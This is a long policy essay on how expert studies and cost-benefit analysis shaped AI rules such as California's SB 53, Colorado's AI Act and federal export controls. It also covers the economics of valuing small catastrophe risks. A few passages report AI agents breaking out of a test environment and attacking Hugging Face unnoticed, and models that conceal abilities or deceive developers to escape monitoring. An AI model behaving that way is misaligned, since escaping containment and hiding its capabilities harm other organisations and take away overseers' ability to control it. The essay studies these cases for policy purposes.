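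Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on 29 September. He objected that it singled out the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it took no account of how people used a model. He also complained that it was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning evidence about where their capabilities were heading. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

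Newsom commissioned the missing analysis the same day. The California Governor's office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024) named three people to help lead the work: the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Newsom promised to work with the legislature in its next session, but the announcement set no date for a report and did not oblige him to follow one. At that point, it looked very much as if he had substituted a study for a bill that had passed.

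The experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, circulated a draft in March 2025 and published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) on 17 June, less than nine months after the veto. They called for transparency requirements and whistleblower protections, under the motto "trust but verify". Wiener rewrote his new bill, SB 53, to match their recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

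### The two bills side by side

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, contains the enacted text of SB 53. Both bills use the same computing power threshold but impose very different duties.

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ training operations and $100 million in computing cost, plus costly adaptations of them | Models above 10²⁶ training operations; the heavier duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million |
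| Before training | Cybersecurity, a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down | No duty |
| Safety plan | Must satisfy a legal standard of reasonable care | Must address a list of topics, but the developer decides how; the developer must publish and follow it |
| Release | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Permitted; the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments |
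| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | No duty; the developer must disclose how far outsiders took part in its assessments |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Largest civil penalty | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Updating the thresholds | Yearly regulations, subject to a new board's approval | Yearly recommendations to the legislature |
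| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | Protection from retaliation |

Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train could have faced a penalty of up to $100 million for a first serious violation, and the state could also have sought damages. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million.

SB 53 requires companies to do more than publish documents. Wiener's office described it in a California State Senate press release as turning developers' voluntary commitments into law. A company now breaks the law if it violates its published safety plan or makes materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large developers must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from models they use internally. But a company can satisfy much of the law with a modest plan. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible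 Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

### How far the study was responsible

The effective delay was shorter than the year between the veto and the signature. SB 1047 would generally have taken effect in January 2025, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026. But SB 1047's main penalties covered only violations from January 2026 onward, and its audits would have started then too. By waiting, Californians lost a year in which developers would have had duties backed mostly by the threat of a court order.

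The loss of SB 1047's stricter duties matters more, and the working group probably wasn't the main cause. Newsom rejected those duties before the group existed. The bill also had powerful opponents. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that it alarmed prominent California politicians, including Nancy Pelosi. And if Newsom's stated objections had been decisive, he should have disliked SB 53 as well, because it uses the same computing threshold he had criticised, exempts smaller companies from most of its duties, and is no more tailored to how people use a model than SB 1047 was.

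In 2025 the study made the pending bill stronger. The version of SB 53 that the state senate passed by 37 votes to 0 dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added requirements for safety plans, transparency reports and incident reports in July, after the experts published their conclusions. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the bill sought to implement the group's recommendations and also called it "narrower than its predecessor".

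The committee wanted to go further and, citing the experts' advice on third-party assessment, proposed annual outside audits from 2030, which would have given the auditing industry time to grow. The final law doesn't require audits. The committee had also suggested a revenue threshold of $100 million, but the final law set it at $500 million. A few other changes made the bill stricter. The July text counted a risk as catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people, and the enacted law lowered that number to 50.

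So some of the weakening happened after the study, despite the experts' recommendations. There is no public record of who asked for each change, but the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it.

New York offers a partial test of what would have happened in California without a study. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 without an equivalent of California's working group. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, that version banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 only after negotiating amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. Both governors therefore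 obtained weaker laws than their legislatures had first passed, although only Newsom had commissioned a study.

The two cases aren't independent, because Hochul could point to California's law as a model. If the California experts helped make transparency the respectable compromise, they may have indirectly weakened New York's law. But legislators had begun moving towards transparency before the experts finished. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced the shift from liability towards transparency in California, New York and Michigan partly to the fight over SB 1047.

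The study's clearest effect was to make it easier for Newsom to sign a law. He had demanded evidence, his own experts had supplied it, and a second veto would have been hard to explain. The California Governor's office described the law as "responsive to the recommendations in the report" in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). In the same announcement, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes endorsed the law, a little cautiously, as a move towards their principles. Newsom might have signed a similar bill without the study, but the strict alternative, SB 1047, was not available. It could have become law over his veto only if two-thirds of each house had voted to override him, which California's legislators have not done to any governor in more than forty years.

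SB 53 as a whole is therefore not a case of substitution, but one of its provisions is. The July version would have let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation. In the final version, legislators removed that power and instead required the Department of Technology to recommend changes each year. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, and the legislature has no duty to act on them. The loss of that power is serious because the law relies on a computing threshold that may become outdated as quickly as the EU's.

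### SB 53 in its first year

California has little official data yet on how the law is working. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised summaries of safety incidents in 2027. In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a long guide to implementing the law. Cuéllar, who had co-led the working group, helped write the guide, so its favourable view of the approach is not independent.

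The Carnegie analysis treats SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws, much as *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) did just after Newsom signed it. The working group's study led to a law that requires companies to keep studying their own models. This requirement is more useful than another expert report because the companies hold most of the relevant information and only a law could make them disclose it.

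But the same writers, who call the law a "critical first step", treat several basic questions as still open, including which companies the policies should cover, how detailed a safety plan must be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They want California to develop better independent evaluation, ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research.

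The reporting rules faced a serious test in July 2026, when AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The California Attorney General's office sued in November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack involved hundreds of agents and lasted about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company days later. On its first page, the complaint invokes California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

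SB 53 fits the Hugging Face attack badly. The law defines a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The version that the Assembly committee considered in July 2025 also included damage to money or property, which would have covered an attack on another company's computers. Legislators removed that wording, which best described the Hugging Face attack, less than a year before it happened. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack under a clause on models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring, but that clause requires a materially greater risk of catastrophe and excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours of any incident that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm because a model acted on its own or a company's controls failed critically. This comparison relies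 on the plain wording of the clauses, which a court might read differently.

### A cost estimate and a much smaller rule

SB 53 did not need an economic assessment because the legislature passed it directly. But before a California agency adopts a regulation with an economic effect above $50 million in a year, it must write a standardised regulatory impact assessment and send it to the state's Department of Finance for comment. The California Privacy Protection Agency had to do this when it proposed rules on automated decision-making technology, which is software that makes or helps make decisions about things such as people's jobs, loans and housing.

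The agency estimated that its rules on automated decisions, cybersecurity audits and privacy risk assessments would cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year. The rules on automated decisions accounted for about $834 million of that. In May 2025, after the agency's board had narrowed those rules, staff estimated their first-year cost at about $143 million. Staff expected that about 90 percent of the businesses originally covered would no longer have to meet the requirements.

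| Rules on automated decisions | Before narrowing | After narrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated first-year cost | $834 million | $143 million |
| Systems covered | Those that substantially help a person decide, as well as those that decide | Those that replace a human decision or nearly do |

Most of the 83 percent saving came from excluding businesses rather than from protecting the same people at lower cost. A lender whose software recommends a refusal can now avoid the rules if an employee genuinely reviews the recommendation. The board also dropped planned duties on targeted advertising and on using personal data to train certain systems. These changes seem to have weakened the rules, although nobody can say how much protection people lost. The agency had put a large monetary value on the cybercrime its security audits might prevent, but had no comparable figure for unfair decisions by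 software.

The timing suggests that the estimate alone did not cause the narrowing. Board members already had the cost figures in November 2024, when they voted 4 to 1 to begin formal rulemaking on the broad version. Alastair Mactaggart, the property developer who had financed the campaigns for California's privacy laws, cast the only vote against. Business groups then attacked the rules and argued that they would cost even more than estimated. In February 2025 a group of legislators questioned whether the agency had authority to regulate AI at all, and in April Newsom sent the agency a letter warning of "substantial costs" and unintended consequences. The board had begun to discuss cuts earlier in April and approved them on 1 May.

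Political pressure explains the timing better than the assessment does, since the pressure is what changed between November and May. But the assessment made that pressure more effective, because opponents could cite billions of dollars in costs from the agency's own document, while supporters of the rules on automated decisions had to argue from examples. Without the estimate, the industry would have commissioned its own figures, which the board could have dismissed more easily.

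### Colorado's task force

Many states have set up bodies to study AI, but Colorado is unusual because it passed its law first. In May 2024 the legislature adopted the Colorado AI Act, which requires developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Governor Jared Polis expressed reluctance when he signed the act and urged legislators to change it before its effective date in February 2026. A task force was to help them decide how to change it.

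In its February 2025 report, the task force sorted the disputed provisions by how close the sides were to agreement, and found firm disagreement on several that mattered most to them. Legislators failed to pass amendments before their regular session ended in May. They tried again in a special session that August but could not agree on who should be liable when a system discriminates. They only postponed the start of the act to 30 June 2026.

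The study was not to blame for that postponement. The task force finished a year before the act's original start date, and its report described the disagreement fairly clearly. Companies, consumer groups and the governor still disagreed after reading it. Opponents also had to win a vote to delay the act, which would otherwise have started on schedule. In most places, a study holds up a rule that does not yet exist, and the rule's supporters are the ones who need the votes.

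Connecticut followed the more usual order of studying the issue before drafting a bill. Its legislature set up a working group in 2023, and Senator James Maroney used the group's work in a 2024 bill on high-risk AI. The state senate passed the bill, but the House did not vote on it after Governor Ned Lamont signalled that he would veto it.

Three traced cases are not enough to estimate what share of state task forces lead to laws. Task forces that publish a report and disband attract little attention, so the failures are probably harder to find than the successes. More broadly, the Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations. Some are forging ahead* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president warned them not to.

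### The federal studies and an unfinished rule

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave federal agencies dozens of AI tasks, many of them reports. In July 2024, the Commerce Department published one of these reports, on models whose parameters anyone can download. It advised against restricting such models for the time being and recommended that the government monitor their risks. The report did not replace a draft rule, but it made a restriction less likely.

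In the same order, Biden also used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, to require companies to tell the government when they trained models using more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed turning this requirement into a regular rule with quarterly reports. It expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies and estimated the total paperwork at 5,000 hours a year.

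Those numbers are tiny for a federal rule, so an elaborate cost-benefit analysis can hardly have delayed it. Officials still took more than ten months to propose it. The comment period closed in October, Donald Trump won the election in November, and on 20 January 2025 he revoked the order behind the proposal. The department never issued the final rule. It might have done so if it had started a few months earlier, but Trump could have repealed a final rule too, though it would have taken longer.

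A House task force of 24 members, half from each party, also studied AI and published a report with 66 findings and 85 recommendations in December 2024. Center Forward's *Navigating a National Patchwork* (2026) explains that the members favoured regulating particular uses of AI, such as medical advice, over a single framework for all industries. Congress did not have to respond, and the report did not quickly lead to a law on frontier models.

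### Restrictions without analysis

The federal government moved much faster in June 2026, when President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which called for a framework under which companies would share their frontier models with the government for review. Just Security points out that the order describes the framework as voluntary and disclaims mandatory licensing. The order also cites no statute that would let the government require a licence.

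On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, and the company withdrew them altogether. The Brennan Center (2026) called the ban "chaotic". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the ban apparently followed a warning from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards, and criticised officials for acting without formal tests or agreed thresholds for danger. The models returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed under government pressure that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations.

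No published cost-benefit analysis appears to have preceded these measures. The usual procedure did not require one because it does not cover executive orders or an instruction to a single company. Congress has also exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions that let judges strike down arbitrary decisions. The strictest federal action on frontier AI so far therefore faced less analytical scrutiny than the 2024 reporting rule, which would only have required companies to complete a form every three months.

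Acting quickly was an advantage if the danger was real. Major federal rules typically take more than a year, and no government should spend that long calculating the costs of an emergency measure that lasts less than three weeks. But without settled criteria, other developers could not tell what would trigger the next ban. Transformer wrote that it was hard to know whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. Stratfor warned that restrictions on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors, the kind of claim an impact assessment would have examined.

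Export law was also a "strained fit" for the job, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog. The essay explains that the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation, would have created an export category for the parameters of advanced models. The Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025 and had to improvise when it wanted to control a model's distribution thirteen months later.

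Urgency is a weaker excuse for the review framework, which officials had the whole summer to prepare. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether companies could share those models with foreign governments. Without seeing the framework, outsiders cannot assess its costs and benefits.

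### The FRONTIER Act

A bill now before Congress would replace this ad hoc approach with a statute. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican who had co-chaired the House task force, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. The bill departs from the task force's advice by regulating developers according to the size of their models rather than how people use them, so it is hard to credit the bill to the study, even though Obernolte helped lead both.

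The FRONTIER Act's main provisions are duties. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) lists requirements for large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and for the very largest to undergo continuing checks by licensed independent verifiers. No study replaces a duty in that outline. The bill would even restore something like the outside audits that were dropped from California's law.

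The bill leaves the Commerce Department to set the minimum content of the frameworks and decide how it licenses verifiers, and analysis would come in when it writes those rules. Unless Congress says otherwise, the rules would face OIRA review and perhaps Trump's order to repeal ten rules for each new one. If developers did not have to comply with the basic duties until the rules were finished, a future administration could stall the law by delaying the rules, without asking Congress to repeal it.

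The less demanding parts have broad support. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* identifies an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks across several state bills. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank usually sceptical of regulation, finds the same basic approach in the laws of California, New York and Illinois and calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes quickly. Independent verification, which California's experts recommended but its legislators left out, is likely to be harder to pass.

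## How does cost-benefit analysis treat a small chance of an AI catastrophe?

British and EU officials assessed their AI rules without putting a money value on preventing a catastrophe, although the arithmetic for doing so is short. If a rule lowers the yearly probability of a disaster by Δp, and the disaster would cause a loss of L, then

expected yearly benefit = Δp × L

A rule that costs C per year pays for itself if Δp × L exceeds C, where Δp is the reduction in the yearly probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss the catastrophe would cause. The break-even reduction is therefore C / L, which officials can calculate without estimating Δp.

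In a deadly disaster, most of L is lost lives. US agencies price these with the value of a statistical life, which officials use to put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death. They infer it mainly from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each receive an extra $1,420 a year for accepting an additional 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they receive $14.2 million for one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, last updated March 2026) currently uses this figure.

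### A testing rule that costs $1 billion

The imaginary testing rule would cost its ten AI developers about $40 million a year. If delayed releases cost their customers another $960 million, the total would be $1 billion. A catastrophe that killed one million people would cause a loss of $14.2 trillion, so the rule would pay for itself if it cut the yearly probability of that catastrophe by 1 in 14,200, or about 0.007 percentage points. A disaster that killed 10,000 people would cause a loss of $142 billion, and the rule would have to cut its yearly probability by about 0.7 percentage points.

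Whether a cut of 1 in 14,200 is plausible depends on the risk without the rule. If a million-death disaster has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, testing has to prevent about 7 percent of such disasters to justify its cost. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the cost would not be justified even if testing prevented all of them. An actual rule would presumably reduce the risk of disasters of several sizes, and officials should add those benefits together.

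Catastrophes also cause economic damage as well as deaths. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, including economic damage. Based on that estimate, lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points is worth $32 billion a year.

The $14.2 million figure comes from wage data on how people treat small risks to themselves while society carries on as usual, so multiplying it by a million may not give the right value for a million deaths at once. Those deaths may well be more than a million times as bad as one, since they could cause hospitals, governments and food supplies to fail. But being off by a factor of two or three in the value of life matters much less than the uncertainty about probability, where informed people can differ by a factor of a thousand.

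### How the benefit shrinks on the way to the summary sheet

An agency can leave a benefit out of the total because it is uncertain, which has the same effect on the total as valuing it at zero. The EPA did this in January, when it announced in its analysis of a rule on combustion turbines that it would no longer put a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026). The agency wrote that its past practice had often given the public "false precision and confidence". ABC News (2026) reported that Lee Zeldin, the head of the EPA, told critics the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits.

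Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* rejects the EPA's reasons as unsupported and notes that regulatory analyses have always contained uncertainty. The EPA was right that a single number can hide a wide range, but it could have published the range. Researchers have studied the health effects of fine particles for decades. An agency that considers that evidence too weak to support a dollar value could never put one on preventing an AI catastrophe, which has no recorded past cases.

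Officials can also miss a rule's benefit by reporting only the most likely outcome. If a disaster has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, the most likely number of deaths in any year is zero with or without the rule, so an analyst who compared only those outcomes would find no benefit. The benefit is the reduction in the average number of deaths. For a disaster that would kill a million people, a 10 percent cut in that chance is worth $1.42 billion a year, enough to justify the testing rule. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) gives a similar example from climate policy, where some of the models behind the US government's estimate of the damage from carbon dioxide leave out extreme warming. Phillips-Robins adds that the Supreme Court has sometimes let agencies round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero.

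The result also depends heavily on whether the analysis counts deaths abroad. The reinstated 2003 Circular A-4 directs agencies to focus on effects on US citizens and residents and to report foreign effects separately. Americans are about 4 percent of the world's population, so if a worldwide catastrophe killed a million people in proportion to population, an American analyst would count about 40,000 of them. The testing rule would then have to be twenty-five times as effective to pass as it would if all the deaths counted. The US government has a selfish reason to count foreign lives if it expects other governments to adopt similar rules, because it gains when they count American lives.

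Discounting has little effect on a rule that costs money every year and reduces the risk in the same year, but it matters when the cost comes first. If $1 billion spent today reduced the chance of a catastrophe only 20 years from now, the reduction needed to justify the cost would rise from 1 in 14,200 to about 1 in 7,900 at a 3 percent discount rate and 1 in 3,700 at 7 percent. US agencies must use both rates.

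| What the analyst counts | Loss | Cut needed if the rule costs $1 billion | Cut needed if it costs $40 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million deaths worldwide | $14.2 trillion | 1 in 14,200 | 1 in 355,000 |
| Only the 40,000 Americans among them | $568 billion | 1 in 568 | 1 in 14,200 |
| 1 million deaths in twenty years, at 7 percent | $3.7 trillion | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 92,000 |
| 10,000 deaths worldwide | $142 billion | 1 in 142 | 1 in 3,550 |

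No choice of discount rate or death toll settles whether the rule would work. For pre-release testing, the effect on risk is roughly

Δp = p × share of the risk that comes from released models × share of dangerous models that tests catch × share of those that developers then fix or withhold

If p is 1 in 1,000 and the three shares are 40, 50 and 50 percent, testing removes a tenth of the risk and the rule passes. If the tests catch only 20 percent of dangerous models, the benefit falls to $568 million a year and the rule fails. That share could well be low. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) points out that testers are limited by the hazards they can imagine, and that a model may conceal what it can do. The share of risk from released models is also uncertain, and a test before release does not prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still using it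 internally.

### What a safety rule can cost

Critics of AI regulation reasonably object to break-even calculations that count only compliance costs, because a month-long test also delays the model's benefits. If each year's new models were worth $12 billion a year more to customers than the old ones, a month's delay would cost $1 billion, many times the testers' fees. This estimate counts only the improvement over existing models because customers can keep using those during the test.

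Some of the benefits lost to delay may be lives saved. If each year's new models saved an extra 1,000 people a year through better medicine, holding them back for a month would lead to about 83 more deaths, valued at $1.2 billion. That would more than double the cost of the testing rule and raise the reduction in risk needed to justify it to about 1 in 6,500. The economist Charles Jones found in 2024 that fairly large risks from AI could be worth taking if AI also greatly reduced ordinary mortality. Because such a comparison has deaths on both sides, a government can't resolve it by putting lives ahead of money.

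Developers might also move abroad. Suppose the ten developers carry equal shares of the risk and testing makes each of them 10 percent safer. If two of them leave for countries without such a rule and become 40 percent riskier than before, the total risk is unchanged, and the government has paid for the tests and lost two companies. This outcome is less likely if the rule covers every model sold in the country, wherever its developer is based. The result depends largely on how many developers would leave, so officials need to estimate that number instead of assuming that none or all of them would.

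### Fat tails

These examples all treat a catastrophe as having one size, but a failure of a given kind could kill a hundred people or a hundred million. Expected deaths depend on how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. Suppose each disaster in a series is ten times as deadly as the one before. If each is a hundred times less likely than the last, the largest contribute almost nothing to expected deaths, and an analyst can ignore them. If each is ten times less likely, they all contribute equally. But if each is only five times less likely, each contributes twice as much as the last, and the rarest disasters account for most of the expected deaths. This last distribution has a fat tail, meaning that its extreme outcomes are likely enough to dominate the average.

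The economist Martin Weitzman made fat tails central to the debate on climate policy. Phillips-Robins illustrates the problem using a UN estimate that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide has a 90 percent chance of causing between two and five degrees of warming. That leaves a chance of about 5 percent of warming above five degrees. If the probabilities follow a normal bell curve, warming above six degrees is very unlikely. If they have a fat tail, there is more than a 1 percent chance of warming above ten degrees. Existing data fit either curve because extreme outcomes are rarely observed.

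Weitzman then combined this uncertainty with a standard assumption in economics, that an extra dollar is worth more to people the poorer they are. In a common version of the assumption, the value of an extra dollar is proportional to

1 / c²

where c is a person's consumption. If a catastrophe cut consumption to a tenth, an extra dollar would be worth a hundred times as much, and if it cut consumption to a hundredth, ten thousand times. The average over all possible futures therefore grows without limit unless each further tenfold fall in consumption is more than a hundred times less likely than the one before. When the tail is too fat for that, the calculation implies that society should give up almost everything it has to reduce the risk. Weitzman called this result the "dismal theorem".

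The usual reply is that the loss cannot be infinite. It can be no larger than the loss from human extinction, and people who drive to work or take dangerous jobs evidently do not treat even their own deaths as infinitely bad. This refutes the literal theorem, but the result of the analysis then depends heavily on where the analyst caps the loss. Richard Posner, a judge and legal scholar, estimated that extinction would cost at least $600 trillion. Valuing all 8.2 billion people at the current US figure per life gives about $116,000 trillion. To justify its cost, the $1 billion testing rule would have to cut the yearly risk of extinction by 1 in 600,000 using Posner's figure, or by 1 in 116 million using the larger one. Phillips-Robins considers any cap somewhat arbitrary but prefers one to giving up on the calculation.

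Fat tails are a reason to take AI catastrophe seriously, but they are a weak argument for any particular rule. They make the loss, L, very large but leave Δp, the rule's effect on the probability of that loss, unknown. A lobbyist could claim that the testing rule would slightly increase the risk of extinction by sending developers abroad, and multiply that increase by the same enormous loss. Posner considered a similar case, in which some scientists suggested that a particle accelerator had a minute chance of destroying the Earth. If the mere suggestion of extinction were enough, regulators would have to stop almost any research that somebody feared.

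Phillips-Robins argues that the more extravagant an estimate is, the more suspicious of it officials should be. Most regulations have modest effects. When a speculative calculation implies that one would save billions of lives, an error is more likely than a policy of unprecedented value. Officials should therefore move their estimate most of the way back towards what similar policies usually achieve. This protects them from wild claims, but it also biases them against the first rule that really does prevent an unprecedented disaster.

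### How much prevention is worth

Shulman and Thornley try to show that ordinary government methods already justify much more spending to prevent catastrophes, without appealing to the interests of future generations. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17 percent over the century, or 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is constant.

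They then consider a $400 billion prevention programme for the coming decade and assume it would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, a little over 5 percent of the total. With a world population below nine billion, the programme would save at least 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. At a deliberately low $7 million per life, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They assume that governments pay the whole cost at the start and receive the whole benefit after ten years, and discount at 7 percent, which leaves $646 billion. With assumptions they consider more realistic, including a risk reduction of half a percentage point, the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

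Shulman and Thornley use cautious figures for everything except the input that most affects the result, which is their assumption that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. They support it by asking readers to imagine a thousand versions of the world and to agree that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of them. That seems modest if Ord's risk estimates are about right. If the true risk is a tenth as large, the programme would have to eliminate more than half of it to achieve the same cut. On their conservative figures, the programme breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 percentage points.

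Their result also provides less support for AI rules than it seems to. Most of the money would go to biological defences such as vaccines and wastewater monitoring. At most $10 billion would go to AI safety and governance research, and they do not assess the effect of imposing a duty on developers. That $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the risk over the decade by about 1 in 65,000. This is a small reduction, but nobody has measured how much such research lowers the risk.

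*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) considers only AI and uses a simple calculation for intuition. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. Spread over twenty years, that could justify spending about 5 percent of GDP annually, depending on how much the spending reduced the risk. For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent, though Jones does not claim this was the right amount.

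In the full model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a one-off risk of extinction. If they spend x, the remaining risk is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk without spending, φ is the share of it that money can remove, and α describes how quickly spending removes that share. People should keep spending until the last dollar is worth as much in safety as in consumption. In his baseline, Jones sets δ₀ at 1 percent over ten years and assumes that half of this risk is removable. He also assumes that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. If the initial risk is half as large, optimal spending falls to 8.3 percent.

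Since nobody knows these inputs, Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and about 65 percent of the runs justified spending at least 1 percent. But in a third of the runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or spending could do little to reduce it. The best amount is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1 percent and the other baseline values are unchanged. According to Gilson (2026), Jones concludes that he cannot give the right number but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

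Jones's average depends on the ranges he chose. He treats spending as equally likely to have any level of effectiveness from zero to nearly complete success, but no experience supports any part of that range, since no country has spent even 1 percent of GDP on AI safety. He also assumes that AI will be developed anyway, so his framework cannot show whether slowing development would be better than paying for research. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, address that question with a different model and find that a planner who could not eliminate the risk of extinction would often prefer not to build AI capable of replacing all human labour. The result reverses only if people's welfare can keep rising without limit as they get richer, so that enormous wealth can outweigh the chance of extinction, an assumption economists cannot test on anyone alive today.

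These estimates mostly show that the testing rule is affordable. Its cost of $1 billion a year is about 0.003 percent of US GDP. At Jones's value of $10 million per life, the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. Ten years of testing would therefore be worth the money if it cut the one-off risk of extinction by about 1 in 340,000, before discounting. Debate about the rule should focus on whether tests catch dangerous models and what developers do afterwards.

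### When nobody can defend a probability

Some critics object to calculating an expected loss at all. Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on or defend any probability for an outcome, so multiplying a probability by a large loss yields an invented number. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King (a former governor of the Bank of England) take this view of pandemics, nuclear annihilation and "our subjection to robots". In passages that Phillips-Robins quotes, they argue that probabilities for such events mislead people and that we can "talk only in terms of stories".

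Phillips-Robins replies that officials have to make decisions, and those decisions imply estimates of probability. People who refuse to estimate the chance of a terrorist attack on the subway still take the subway, so they must think the chance is small. Likewise, a minister who rejects the $1 billion testing rule as too expensive has in effect assumed that it would cut the risk of a million-death disaster by less than 1 in 14,200. Stating that assumption at least lets other people challenge it.

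This reply is only partly convincing. A decision shows only whether someone's implied probability is above or below a threshold, and only if the decision was about risk. The minister may have rejected the rule because of a trade dispute. Having to act on an implied probability also doesn't make it reliable. Phillips-Robins quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who observed that one could get a political scientist to state the odds that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but that nobody would consider acting on them.

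Phillips-Robins's practical proposal is easier to defend than his theory. He would have agencies calculate costs and benefits as far as they can and, whenever the result depends on a tiny probability of a huge loss, also give a persuasive explanation in words. For the testing rule, officials would publish the break-even figure and the range of expert estimates, and describe which dangerous abilities the tests can detect and what would happen when they found one. If the estimated benefits exceeded the costs but nobody could explain how testing would stop a disaster, the agency should not adopt the rule on the numbers alone.

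Kay and King's approach would also help with that explanation. A detailed story about a terrorist who uses an AI model to design a nerve agent lets officials ask whether a test would have exposed the model's ability, and whether the terrorist could have designed the agent without the model. But a story doesn't show how much to spend on preventing the attack, so officials who rely on stories alone can't explain why they would impose a rule that costs $1 billion but not one that costs $100 billion.

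Others would replace the calculation with the precautionary principle, which holds that governments should not wait for scientific certainty before preventing serious harm. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that the principle is already part of international law and, together with the right to life, obliges states to regulate the risk of extinction from AI. If they are right, no government could cite the lack of agreed probabilities as a reason for doing nothing. But this duty would not specify which measure to adopt. A government could try to meet it with testing, licensing or a ban, whose costs differ by many billions of dollars.

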